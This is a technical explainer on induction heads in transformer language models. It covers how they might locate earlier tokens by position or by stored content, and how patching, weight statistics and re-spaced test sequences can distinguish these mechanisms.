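# Position and content in induction heads, and how shuffling activation sites tells them apart

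## How an induction head works and where position could enter

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, that continues patterns from earlier in a text. If A is followed by B and then appears again later, the head reads from B at the second A and raises the probability that B comes next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described these heads in two-layer models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then found them in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what trained networks compute, often use induction heads as a test case because they can follow the whole mechanism in small models.

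An induction head might find the token after the earlier A by its position in the sequence or by what earlier layers have stored there. On most text, both methods select the same token. One way to tell them apart is to reorder the vectors stored at several positions and check whether the head's attention follows the vectors or stays with the positions. The result depends on what those vectors contain and how the model represents position.

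The same short sequence serves as the example throughout. BOS marks the beginning, and the model should predict B after the last token.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | BOS | A | B | C | D | E | A |
| Token before it | none | BOS | A | B | C | D | E |

### Tokens, states and attention

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer adds to the vector at every position. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream, and the "state" at a position is that total at a given layer. At the bottom of the network, the state at position 2 encodes the identity of B and perhaps its position. At the top, the model converts the state at position 6 into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and these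 logits determine the probabilities for the next token.

Attention heads are the only parts of the network that move information from one position to another. From the state $x_i$ at position $i$ a head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$, where the $W$s are matrices learned in training. It scores each position $j$ up to and including $i$ by the dot product $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j$, which is large when the query and the key point the same way. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

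$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

Suppose that at position 6 the score is 6 for position 2 and 0 for the other six positions. Position 2 then gets a weight of $403/409$, or about 0.985, so a modest difference in score produces sharply focused attention.

The head's output at position $i$ is a weighted sum of values, which a fourth matrix $W_O$ maps back into the residual stream:

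$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j$$

The attention weights $A_{ij}$ are the head's *routing*, which determines which positions it reads from. The vectors $W_O W_V x_j$ are its *content*, the information it takes from each position. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable. One can record a head's attention weights in one run, then hold them fixed in another while changing only the values.

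The two factors are separate in the arithmetic, but both depend on the state $x_2$, which produces the key and the value at position 2. Overwriting that state changes what the head would copy from position 2, and may also change whether the head attends there.

### The two-step circuit

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and it must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The definition does not specify how the head computes this attention pattern.

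A single head in the first layer cannot perform induction by matching tokens. The attention score between positions 6 and 2 depends on the states at those two positions, and the state at position 2 enters the first layer with no information about its neighbour A. An earlier head has to add that information, so the circuit needs two steps.

In the previous-token step, a head in an early layer attends from each position to the one before it and adds the previous token's identity to the current position's state. It writes this identity in different directions from those that hold the current token, so that the two do not interfere. The state at position 2 now holds B and a tag for "after A", the state at position 3 holds C and "after B", and so on along the bottom row of the table.

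In the induction step, a head in a later layer forms its query at position 6 from the current token, A. Its keys draw on the tags. Writing $t_i$ for the vector of the token at position $i$, the score is roughly

$$s_{ij} \approx t_i^{\top} M\, t_{j-1}$$

where the matrix $M$ gives a high value when both tokens are the same. For $i = 6$ the only match is $j = 2$, since position 1 holds A. Attention goes to position 2, the head copies the identity of B into the state at position 6, and the logit of B rises.

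Olsson and colleagues note that information about the attended token, here B, is almost irrelevant to the attention score but essential to the output. If Z replaces B, the head should still attend to position 2 but copy Z instead. So when later sections describe a head as matching on stored content, that content is the tag.

Elhage and colleagues name the links between heads after the part of the later head they feed. In key composition (K-composition), an earlier head's output feeds the later head's keys, as in the circuit above. Query composition feeds its queries, and value composition feeds its values, the information it passes on. Ordinary left-to-right models rely mainly on key composition for induction, because the current token is visible and can supply the query by itself. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) studies six masked diffusion language models, which fill blanks anywhere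 in a text. At a blank there is no current token to look up, so an early head that copies neighbouring tokens has to help build the query as well as the key. The term in which this head supplies both contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 to the attention score, while every other term contributed less than 2.4.

An experiment by Olsson and colleagues supports this reading of the previous-token step. They changed the architecture so that each key could mix with the key one position earlier, in a learned proportion. One-layer models, which otherwise form no induction heads and gain little from long contexts, then abruptly got better at using context, as deeper models do. The extra layer therefore appears to serve mainly to get A into the key at B's position.

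### Position in the state, or position at the slot

The score $q_i \cdot k_j$ has no term for position, so without added positional information, reordering the earlier states would only reorder the scores. Models add this information in two main ways, and moving a state has very different effects under each.

The older way is a learned absolute position embedding. The model has one vector $p_j$ for each index $j$ and adds it to the token's vector at the start, so that $x_j = t_j + p_j$. GPT-2 works like this. If a first-layer head multiplies out its score, ignoring the rescaling that real models apply before each layer, it gets four terms:

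$$(t_i + p_i)^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K (t_j + p_j) = t_i^{\top} W t_j + t_i^{\top} W p_j + p_i^{\top} W t_j + p_i^{\top} W p_j$$

with $W = W_Q^{\top} W_K$. The last term compares positions alone and lets a head favour a particular index or a particular distance. Elhage and colleagues liken position embeddings to addresses for tokens. Since the address is part of the state, it also enters the value, and a head can copy it elsewhere. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports heads that do this: what they move is a tag of the attended token's absolute position. Other heads in the same study produce a position signal without moving one. They attend to BOS, whose value is the same vector for every query, and the strength of that attention varies with the position of the query.

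Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced the main alternative, rotary position embedding or RoPE, which Llama 3 and Gemma use. RoPE adds nothing to the state. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the position, at the moment when the head computes its scores. If $R^i$ stands for the rotation at position $i$, the score becomes

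$$(R^i q_i)^{\top}(R^j k_j) = q_i^{\top} R^{\,j-i} k_j$$

so the rotation enters only through the distance $j - i$. As *Translution* (2025) sets out, values get no rotation at all. The pairs turn at different speeds. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, give one radian per token for the fastest and, with the default settings, about a ten-thousandth of that for the slowest. Between positions 6 and 2 the fastest pair turns by 4 radians, well over half a circle, and the slowest by 0.0004, which is next to nothing. Fast pairs suit a head that needs an exact distance. Slow pairs let a head compare stored content with little regard to distance, and Barbero and colleagues suspect that Gemma 7B uses them for that.

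Suppose the state at position 2 is written into position 4. With absolute embeddings, the state still contains $p_2$, so a later head whose query matches address 2 will find it at position 4. With RoPE, the state gets the rotation for position 4, so a head at position 6 scores it as two tokens back. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied used sinusoidal embeddings but behave like RoPE models here, because they added the embeddings only to the inputs of the queries and keys, so position never entered the residual stream or the values.

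A hidden state in a RoPE model can still carry positional information. Barbero and colleagues cite a proof that a network could in principle recover absolute position solely because each position attends only to what comes before it, though they doubt this matters in practice. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) measures positional information in a model with multi-head latent attention, which compresses stored content into a small vector and carries position in a separate RoPE channel. Simple classifiers trained on the content vector identified entities almost perfectly and placed tokens in the correct one of 16 position bins 13 to 22 per cent of the time. The paper calls the position result near chance, but guessing among 16 equal bins would be right about 6 per cent of the time, so the content vector seems to carry a little positional information.

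### Three hypotheses about the induction step

The previous-token head is positional whichever hypothesis about the induction head is true, because it always attends one position back. Barbero and colleagues show a head in Gemma 7B's first layer that does this whatever the tokens are, and they prove that a head with no positional encoding could not. Evidence of positional attention in an early layer therefore doesn't show which hypothesis is true. The hypotheses disagree about why the later induction head attends from position 6 to position 2.

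Under *fixed-slot routing*, the head chooses where to attend by position. The rule might be an index ("attend to position 2") or a distance ("attend four tokens back"), and the head copies whatever is in that slot. A head that only did this would be a poor induction head on varied text, but it could still look like one on test sequences that always put the answer in the same place.

In *content matching*, the account given above, the query for A matches the tag for "after A", and the head attends to wherever that tag is.

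The *positional pointer* uses both content and position. An earlier head finds the previous A by its content and passes that token's position to the induction head, which shifts it by one to attend to B. This shift happens in the induction head's query instead of in the previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of such a mechanism in GPT-2.

Each hypothesis's prediction when B moves depends on what moves with it. Swapping only the tokens B and C gives BOS A C B D E A. Position 2 still holds the token after A, so all three hypotheses predict that the head attends there and copies C, and this edit can't tell them apart. An edit that can has to move the pair A B, change the spacing, or move the stored state of B after the previous-token step has tagged it. The table gives the position that the final A attends to, with the token copied from there in brackets.

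| Edit | Fixed index (2) | Fixed distance (4 back) | Positional pointer | Content matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: BOS A B C D E A | 2 (B) | 2 (B) | 2 (B) | 2 (B) |
| Pair moved: BOS C D A B E A | 2 (D) | 2 (D) | 4 (B) | 4 (B) |
| Token added before the pair: BOS F A B C D E A | 2 (A) | 3 (B) | 3 (B) | 3 (B) |
| Token added after the pair: BOS A B C D E F A | 2 (B) | 3 (C) | 2 (B) | 2 (B) |
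| States at 2 and 4 swapped, position applied at the slot | 2 (D) | 2 (D) | 2 (D) | 4 (B) |
| States at 2 and 4 swapped, position carried in the state | 4 (B) | 4 (B) | 4 (B) | 4 (B) |

In the two rows with swapped states, the swap happens after the tags and any pointer are in place but before the induction head computes its scores. The pointer and content-matching hypotheses predict the same attention after any edit to the text, so editing the text can't tell them apart. Swapping states can, but only if the model applies position at the slot. In a model with absolute embeddings, each state carries its position information with it, so every hypothesis predicts that attention will follow the state.

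Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, turned the contrast between place and content into definitions. They write the score as $L(x_i, i, x_j, j)$, with the stored vectors and the positions as separate inputs. A head acts *positionally* on an input if its score at each position stays the same under every reordering $\pi$ of the earlier vectors:

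$$L(x_i, i, x_{\pi(j)}, j) = L(x_i, i, x_j, j)$$

It acts *symbolically* if each vector keeps its score wherever it goes:

$$L(x_i, i, x_j, \pi(j)) = L(x_i, i, x_j, j)$$

Urrutia and colleagues prove that the variance of a head's scores over the earlier positions is at most the mean squared violation of the positional condition plus that of the symbolic condition. A head that satisfied both conditions would therefore have to spread its attention evenly over those positions. An induction head that puts most of its attention on one earlier token must violate at least one condition, and may partly violate both. In the Gemma-2, Qwen-2 and Llama-3 models they examined, symbolic heads favoured the slow rotations of RoPE and positional heads favoured moderately faster ones.

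The difficulty in the last row of the table also affects the definitions. When the address $p_j$ is inside $x_j$, the score has no separate dependence on $j$, so a head that attends strictly by address counts as symbolic. The definitions also don't cover the pointer, because it is a relation between two heads and they apply to one head at a time.

### Patching, ablation and logit difference

Activation patching is the standard way to intervene on stored states. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt (the donor run) and saves the activation at some site, defined by a layer, a token position and sometimes a head. The experimenter then writes that activation into a run on another prompt (the target run). The effect is the change in the target run's output.

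Take the running example as donor and BOS A D C B E A as target. Unpatched, the target should predict D. If patching in the donor's state from position 2, saved after the previous-token step, makes the target predict B, that state was enough to change the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Denoising puts activations from an intact prompt into a run on a corrupted one and tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted activations into the intact run and tests whether the behaviour needed the originals. The results can differ, for instance when two heads do the same job and either is enough.

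The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of one answer minus that of another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends it, using "Paris" minus "Rome" as an example; here it would be B minus D. Probabilities can be misleading because the same change in logit difference can change them by very different amounts. If B and D are the only serious candidates, a patch that moves the difference from −2 to 0 raises the probability of B from 0.12 to 0.50, while one that moves it from 4 to 6 raises it from 0.982 to 0.998. The logit difference can also mislead, since a patch that merely disrupts the target run moves a negative difference towards zero. Only a difference well above zero shows that the patch has brought in B.

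Ablation removes a component instead of replacing its activation. The simplest way to ablate a head is to set its output to zero. Olsson and colleagues distinguish full ablation from pattern-preserving ablation, which removes the head's contribution to later heads' outputs but leaves their attention patterns unchanged. Fully ablating the previous-token head strips the tags from the keys and should ruin the induction head's routing, whereas a pattern-preserving ablation leaves that routing intact.

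Neither tool, in its usual form, can distinguish the hypotheses. In the patch above, the donor state came from position 2 and went into position 2, so a head that always reads four positions back and a head that matches the tag for "after A" would both have picked up B from it.

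## What the weights and constructions show

A head can only follow a rule that its weights can express. Researchers have studied these rules without patching. They write weights by hand that perform induction, to show which rules are possible, and they compute statistics from the weights of trained models, to show which rules training tends to produce.

### Key composition written out as matrices

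In *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, Wang and Sato (2025) build on work by Bietti and colleagues to give a full set of weights for the key-composition circuit. They treat a matrix as a lookup table. Random unit vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, so the matrix $u v^{\top}$ maps $v$ to $u$ and maps the other random vectors to nearly zero. A sum of such matrices stores many pairs.

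In a model with absolute position embeddings, the previous-token head leaves its queries unchanged and uses the key matrix

$$W_K^{(1)} = \sum_t p_t\, p_{t-1}^{\top}$$

which turns each position's address into the next one. In the running example, position 1 has the key $p_2$, and this matches the query at position 2. Position 2 therefore attends to position 1 and copies A's vector into its own state through a matrix $\Phi$, the product of the head's output and value matrices. The copied vector $\Phi t_A$ is the tag for "after A".

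The induction head also leaves its queries unchanged. Its key matrix is

$$W_K^{(2)} = \sum_k t_k\, (\Phi t_k)^{\top}$$

which turns the tag for "after A" back into A's own vector. The key at position 2 then matches the query at position 6. An output matrix that pairs each token's value with its logit completes the copy.

Position vectors appear only in the first of these matrices, so only the previous-token head uses position. Each state still contains its address, but $W_K^{(2)}$ doesn't use it. Wang and Sato also give a version for relative positions, in which a single vector represents "one token back" and only the first layer's key matrix changes.

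These weights need scaling up before they work well. A score of 1 against zeros gives the previous token a weight of $e/(t+e-1)$ among $t$ visible tokens, which is 0.58 for three tokens but only 0.01 for 256. With large enough multipliers, Wang and Sato show that the logit of a token $v$ after the current token $q$ is approximately

$$\xi_v \approx \log \pi(v \mid q) + \tau\, \frac{f(v)}{\sum_{v'} f(v')}$$

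Here $\pi(v \mid q)$ is how often $v$ follows $q$ in the training data, $f(v)$ is how often it has done so in the prompt, and $\tau$ is the strength of the induction head's output. The formula leaves out a small correction for prompts that begin with $q$. It does not depend on the positions of the earlier pairs, as content matching requires. With small multipliers, those positions do affect the output, because the previous-token head spreads its attention and writes weaker tags later in the sequence. An effect of position on the output can therefore come from an imprecise previous-token head, even if the induction head matches purely on content.

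Training can produce this imprecision. With absolute embeddings, a model has to learn each pair of neighbouring positions separately, and in Wang and Sato's analysis of a single training step, the associations are weaker at later positions. They also trained two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens. The model with absolute positions failed to store most of the associations beyond position 128, while the one with relative positions stored over 90 per cent of the associations it needed.

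### Pointer arithmetic

The positional pointer relies on query composition. Elhage and colleagues note that this second algorithm is available when position embeddings are in the residual stream. In the running example, the early head copies the address $p_1$ into the state at position 6. The later head's query matrix then turns $p_1$ into $p_2$. Its keys are the addresses of the positions, so the best match is position 2, and no tag is needed there.

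The shift is easy to compute if the embeddings are sinusoidal. The address of position $n$ then consists of pairs $(\cos \alpha n, \sin \alpha n)$, each with its own speed $\alpha$, and rotating a pair by $\alpha$ moves it on by one position:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \cos\alpha & -\sin\alpha \\ \sin\alpha & \cos\alpha \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \cos \alpha n \\ \sin \alpha n \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos \alpha (n+1) \\ \sin \alpha (n+1) \end{pmatrix}$$

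The rotation is the same for every $n$, so one fixed query matrix works throughout the sequence. If the pointer holds position $m$, each pair adds a term proportional to $\cos \alpha(m+1-j)$ to the score of position $j$, and the total peaks at $j = m+1$. Learned embeddings often develop a similar wave-like structure. If they don't, a matrix can still store the shift separately for each position, as $W_K^{(1)}$ does.

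In the early head, the A at position 6 also matches itself. Unless the head suppresses that match, it fetches a blend of $p_1$ and $p_6$, which the shift turns into a blend of $p_2$ and $p_7$. Position 7 doesn't exist yet, so the later head should still favour position 2, but with a weaker signal. Several earlier copies of A would dilute the pointer further. Key composition avoids this because every position keeps its own tag.

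Researchers generally think that pointer arithmetic forms less easily than key composition. Training has to produce one head that moves positions and another that calculates with them, whereas key composition only needs a head that copies from the neighbouring token. The architecture also matters, because a RoPE model would have to reconstruct position in its states before a head could pass it on. GPT-2, where Olsson and colleagues found signs of a pointer, has positions in its states from the start.

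The two circuits store their intermediate results at different positions. Deleting the tag at position 2 should disable key composition and leave the pointer circuit intact, while deleting the early head's output at position 6 should do the opposite.

### Induction without positional encoding

Wang and Sato also state that a three-layer transformer with suitable weights can perform induction without positional encoding. This is compatible with the proof by Barbero and colleagues that a head without positional encoding cannot act as a previous-token head, if the extra layer supplies the positional information. The layer can do this because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.

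A first-layer head can attend equally to all visible positions, with a value of 1 for BOS and 0 for every other token. Its output is then different at every position: 1/2 at position 1, 1/3 at position 2 and 1/7 at position 6. A feed-forward layer, which transforms each state separately, can turn that number into an address. The other two layers can then run the usual induction circuit.

In such a model, as with absolute embeddings, a state moved to another position would still carry information about its original position. Swapping states therefore doesn't necessarily separate position from content, even when the model has no positional encoding.

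### Links between heads in trained models

Elhage and colleagues measure key composition between an earlier head 1 and a later head 2 with the ratio

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}$$

where $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, and the Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The ratio is large when the later head's keys read from the directions that the earlier head writes to. They subtract the value expected for random matrices.

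"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports that the induction heads in its two-layer model had strong key composition with a single previous-token head. A software bug, found later, had made the original plot measure something narrower. The corrected plot still shows this link, but it also shows that two of the induction heads drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The tags that induction heads match against in trained models can therefore describe more than the one preceding token.

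A large ratio doesn't show whether a match raises or lowers the attention score. To find out, Elhage and colleagues looked at the eigenvalues of the induction step's full matching matrix $M$, which includes the previous-token head's contribution. Mostly positive eigenvalues suggest that tokens score highly against themselves. The induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matching and copying.

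Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, looked for the same link in two larger models, ranking every earlier head by its key composition with each of three induction heads per model. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 (layer 4, head 11), the model's best-known previous-token head, ranked first all three times, out of 60 or 72 candidates. In Pythia-410m, which uses RoPE, head 5.2 ranked first all three times, out of 128 to 176. Six induction heads in two models is a small sample, but the same kind of head is unlikely to rank first every time by chance. Key composition therefore looks real in both models, though GPT-2 could still use a pointer alongside it.

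### What symmetry reveals about a head

Li's main analysis considers each head's matrix $M = W_Q^{\top} W_K$ by itself, without the earlier head's contribution. Any such matrix is the sum of two parts:

$$M_S = \tfrac{1}{2}(M + M^{\top}), \qquad M_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(M - M^{\top})$$

Swapping the query and key states leaves the symmetric part's score unchanged and changes the sign of the antisymmetric part's score. A head that matches like with like can be purely symmetric. Li's directional fraction, $\lVert M_A \rVert_F / \lVert M \rVert_F$, measures the antisymmetric share and is about 0.71 for random matrices. A second statistic is the share of total eigenvalue size that comes from positive eigenvalues. Li treats a high value as a sign of matching on content.

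Before running the analysis, Li predicted that induction heads would be directional, but the result was the opposite. The table gives Spearman correlations across GPT-2's 144 heads. These compare how two measures rank the heads, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

| Statistic | Previous-token score | Duplicate-token score | Induction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional fraction | 0.47 | −0.59 | −0.50 |
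| Share of positive eigenvalues | −0.63 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

Induction heads resemble duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token. Li's explanation is that the previous-token head has already accounted for token order, so the induction head only has to match identical tokens. The analysis plan included this explanation before Li computed the correlations.

Wang and Sato's construction shows that content matching alone doesn't require a symmetric matrix, so the explanation needs a further assumption. If tags and tokens occupy separate directions, the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of $W_K^{(2)}$ are equally large, and its directional fraction is 0.71, the same as for a random matrix. The more symmetric heads in GPT-2 suggest either that tags overlap with token vectors there, or that heads with high induction scores also match identical tokens directly.

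Li also removed the antisymmetric part of one head at a time. Removing it from induction head 5.1 raised the loss on an induction task from 0.21 to 1.77, while removing it from induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 added only about 0.03. The construction may explain the large effect. Without its antisymmetric part, the head at position 6 gives half its original score to position 2, where the tag "after A" matches position 6's token, A. It gives the other half to position 5, where the token E matches position 6's tag, "after E". Attention then splits between B and E. Position plays no part in this failure, so a head that depends on its antisymmetric part isn't necessarily positional.

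A symmetric profile doesn't rule out attention by position either. With absolute embeddings, neighbouring positions can have similar addresses, so a head can find its neighbour by matching similar addresses. The five strongest previous-token heads in GPT-2 attend by position, yet they mostly have symmetric, content-like profiles. A pointer also compares addresses in its last step. Li's result for GPT-2 therefore fits both content matching and a pointer.

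### How strongly induction heads couple to RoPE

Weights are more informative in RoPE models, because position enters the score through a known rotation. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measures how much that rotation can change a head's scores. Let $R(\Delta)$ be the rotation for a distance of $\Delta$ tokens and $I$ the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Bento's statistic is

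$$\rho = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{\Delta \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{\lVert W_Q^{\top} [R(\Delta) - I]\, W_K \rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_Q^{\top} W_K \rVert_F^2}$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ contains the distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the length of the context. The numerator is the part of the matching matrix that changes with distance, and the denominator is the part that remains without rotation.

In the simplest case, a head uses one RoPE pair that turns by $\theta$ per token, and each term equals $2 - 2\cos(\Delta\theta)$. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token, and its terms average about 2 over distances up to 1,024. The slowest turns by a ten-thousandth of a radian per token, and its term is only 0.01 at a distance of 1,024. So $\rho$ is low for heads that rely on slow pairs and high for heads that rely on fast ones. This fits the finding of Barbero and colleagues and of Urrutia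 and colleagues that different heads use the fast and slow pairs.

Bento proves that if $\rho$ is zero, the score between two given states is the same at every distance in $\mathcal{D}$. Such a head couldn't use RoPE to implement "attend four tokens back". Bento then compares $\rho$ with induction scores measured on repeated random sequences.

| Model | Spearman correlation | Where the ten strongest induction heads fall |
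|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% of $\rho$ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

In all four models, heads with weaker coupling to RoPE tend to have higher induction scores. This is the best evidence from the weights against fixed-distance routing, because $\rho$ measures the mechanism through which a RoPE head would most easily learn to attend at a fixed distance.

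Li found the complementary pattern in previous-token heads by measuring the imaginary share of eigenvalue size. A larger share is a sign that a matrix rotates vectors. Li ranked the heads within each of seven models by this share and took the median percentile of the five strongest previous-token heads. The median was 79 to 89 in the three RoPE models and 14 to 23 in the three with absolute embeddings. It was 26 in BLOOM, which instead penalizes attention scores more at greater distances. The RoPE models don't overlap with the other four, but with only seven models the lowest p-value the test could give was 0.029.

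An ablation connects this pattern to induction. For each RoPE pair, the score varies with distance through a cosine term and a sine term. The cosine term treats distances forwards and backwards alike, and the sine term distinguishes them. Li removed the sine term from one head at a time, and in every model the largest rise in induction loss came from one of the two strongest previous-token heads:

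| Model | Head | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 5.2 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.26 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

Li overstates the result in the abstract by claiming that this ablation "eliminates induction". Even a loss of 2.24 corresponds to a probability of about 0.11 for the correct token, which is far above chance for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

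Removing the sine term from a single head changed the loss by less than 0.01 for between 92 and 99 per cent of heads. Among heads that attend little to the previous token, which should include the induction heads, the largest change was 0.17. No single induction head seems to depend heavily on the sine term. But other heads may compensate when one head loses its sine term, and the cosine term, which Li left in place, can also favour a particular distance.

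### Induction when the answer can come later

The masked diffusion models in *Induction in Both Directions* can also use the text after a blank, and their induction circuit has two pathways. One first-layer head writes the identity of the previous token into each state, and another writes the identity of the next token. Some second-layer induction heads match the left neighbour of the blank to the left neighbour of the source, and others match the right neighbours. Ablating the main previous-token head lowered the induction score by 2.1 to 3.3 nats across six models, and ablating the main next-token head lowered it by 1.6 to 3.3. (The score is the gain in the log-probability of the correct token when the sequence repeats, and a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm.)

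The study also used a prompt in which the two pathways supported different answers. The prompt had a blank between X and Y. One earlier passage matched only X and supported the answer A, while another matched only Y and supported B. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Ablating the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards B, and ablating the next-token head shifted it towards A. The information that the early heads had written about the neighbours determined which answer the model copied.

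The two-layer models scored almost equally well whether the source came before the blank (4.13 nats) or after it (4.07). Heads that attend at a fixed distance could also produce these scores, because the test sequences repeat after 256 tokens and the source is always 256 positions away. But masking the tokens near the blank lowered the score to about 0.5, which wouldn't have happened if the heads attended by distance alone, since the source was still at the same distance.

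The study's breakdown of attention scores included position embeddings, so the limit of 2.4 on every term except neighbour matching applies to them too. A contribution of 2.4 would still multiply an attention weight by 11 relative to the others, so the breakdown shows that neighbour matching dominates but doesn't rule out a positional contribution. The models were also small, with two or three layers and no feed-forward layers.

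### Separate channels for content and position

*Through the Bottleneck* examines a latent-attention model in which each head's key has 48 numbers computed from the compressed content vector and 16 that carry RoPE. The head's values come only from the compressed vector, so a pointer would have to pass through it.

All five induction heads the study detected are in layer 12. There, the position classifier was right 21.7 per cent of the time on the compressed vector and 37.2 per cent on the full state. It divided each 128-token passage into 16 bins of eight positions, so even a correct answer would be too coarse for a pointer, which has to identify a single token. However, the classifiers were linear and could have missed position stored in a more complicated form.

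This makes a pointer less likely in that model, but it doesn't settle how the induction heads choose where to attend. Their keys still include 16 RoPE numbers computed from the full state, and the study didn't test whether removing these changes attention. The induction heads were also weak, with scores between 0.19 and 0.25, and the results come from one training run of a 114-million-parameter model.

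### What a head can match and what it uses

Bento describes $\rho$ as a measure of capacity, so a head with a high $\rho$ may still ignore position on a given prompt. Because $\rho$ only covers what RoPE adds when the head computes its scores, a head with a low $\rho$ can also attend by position if earlier layers have put position into the states. The statistic also weighs all possible states equally, while real states occupy only some directions. A positional term that is small across the whole matrix could still determine which of two tokens with similar scores gets more attention on a real prompt.

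Bento also concludes that a low $\rho$ is necessary but not sufficient for induction. The correlations don't establish necessity. In Mistral-7B, the lowest 30 per cent is about 300 heads, and most of the heads included in a model-wide correlation aren't induction heads. An individual induction head could therefore rely on distance even when the overall trend is strong.

Li's training experiments show a further problem with inferring a mechanism from the form of the weights, which is that the form training usually produces is not the only one that works. Li trained small two-layer models on a task that requires induction and penalised particular kinds of weights. Models with absolute embeddings normally learned the task in about 600 steps. When Li forced their matching matrices to be symmetric, they learned it equally well but took about 1,740 steps. RoPE models without the sine term still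 formed previous-token heads, but took about 1.4 times as long as usual.

The same problem arises for individual heads. Across GPT-2, none of Li's statistics predicted which heads would need their antisymmetric part, with correlations of roughly 0.1 or less. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 are both induction heads that take their keys mainly from head 4.11, but removing the antisymmetric part badly damaged only head 5.1. Li found this difference by changing the heads and running the model.

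## Tests that move, scramble or re-space the tokens

The easiest way to test a running model is to change the text it reads. If an experimenter moves or scrambles the tokens, a head that matches content should follow the match, while a head with a fixed slot should keep attending to the same place. This can only tell the two apart if the match moves relative to the slot, which the most common test for induction heads doesn't ensure.

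### The repeated random sequence

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads using a test that repeats a random sequence of tokens once, as in A B C D E A B C D E. They use random tokens because in ordinary text a head can guess the next word well without finding an earlier match. In the second copy of the random sequence, the only useful guide to the next token is the first copy.

The prefix-matching score is the average attention that each token in the second copy of a sequence gives to the token that followed it in the first copy. In the sequence A B C... A B C..., a head scores 1 if the second A gives all its attention to the first B, the second B gives all its attention to the first C, and so on. Olsson and colleagues average the score over ten examples and find a continuum of scores, with a group of heads far above chance.

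Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, compute the score for a sequence of $N$ tokens with a formula equivalent to

$$\frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} a_{N+k,\;k+1}$$

where $a_{i,j}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, counting from 1. Every term in the sum covers the same distance, $N-1$ tokens.

In the five-token example, the second A is at position 6 and should attend to B at position 2. The second B is at position 7 and should attend to C at position 3. Every target is four tokens back, so a head that always looks four tokens back gets a perfect score without comparing any tokens. If it also copies what it reads, it predicts the whole second copy correctly and meets both parts of the definition of an induction head.

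How serious this is depends on the model's training data. Bajaj and colleagues use $N = 1000$, and a rule for looking exactly 999 tokens back would rarely help a language model predict ordinary text. A rule of this kind would help much more if a small model were trained only on sequences that repeat after a fixed number of tokens. Olsson and colleagues also found that, in their small attention-only models, their score correlated well with a measure, computed from the weights, of how strongly each head matches the current token to the token before each earlier position. High scores in those models therefore do seem to reflect matching.

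Solving the problem requires changing the prompt, not just the formula. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) score a head by adding up its attention wherever the current token equals the token before the attended one, then dividing by the head's total attention. But on an exact repeat, this picks out the same pairs of positions as the formula above, so the fixed-distance head does just as well.

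### Varying the spacing

The simplest change is to test repeats of several lengths. If the repeated sequence has eight tokens instead of five, the correct target is seven tokens back, and a head that always attends four tokens back scores zero.

Small models trained on repeating blocks show how varying the block length limits a positional strategy. Each training sequence repeats one random block of 16 to 48 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 256. In a one-layer model with two heads, neither head can read what the other has written, so the model can't build the usual circuit. Its heads spread their attention over positions roughly one block back. This shortcut lowers the loss on the repeated tokens from about 5.7 to 2.8, but the induction score never gets much above 0.06. These figures are consistent, because copying from a position that receives 6 per cent of the attention would give the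 correct token a probability of about 0.06, which corresponds to a loss of 2.8. If every block had 32 tokens, a head that looked 31 back could score perfectly.

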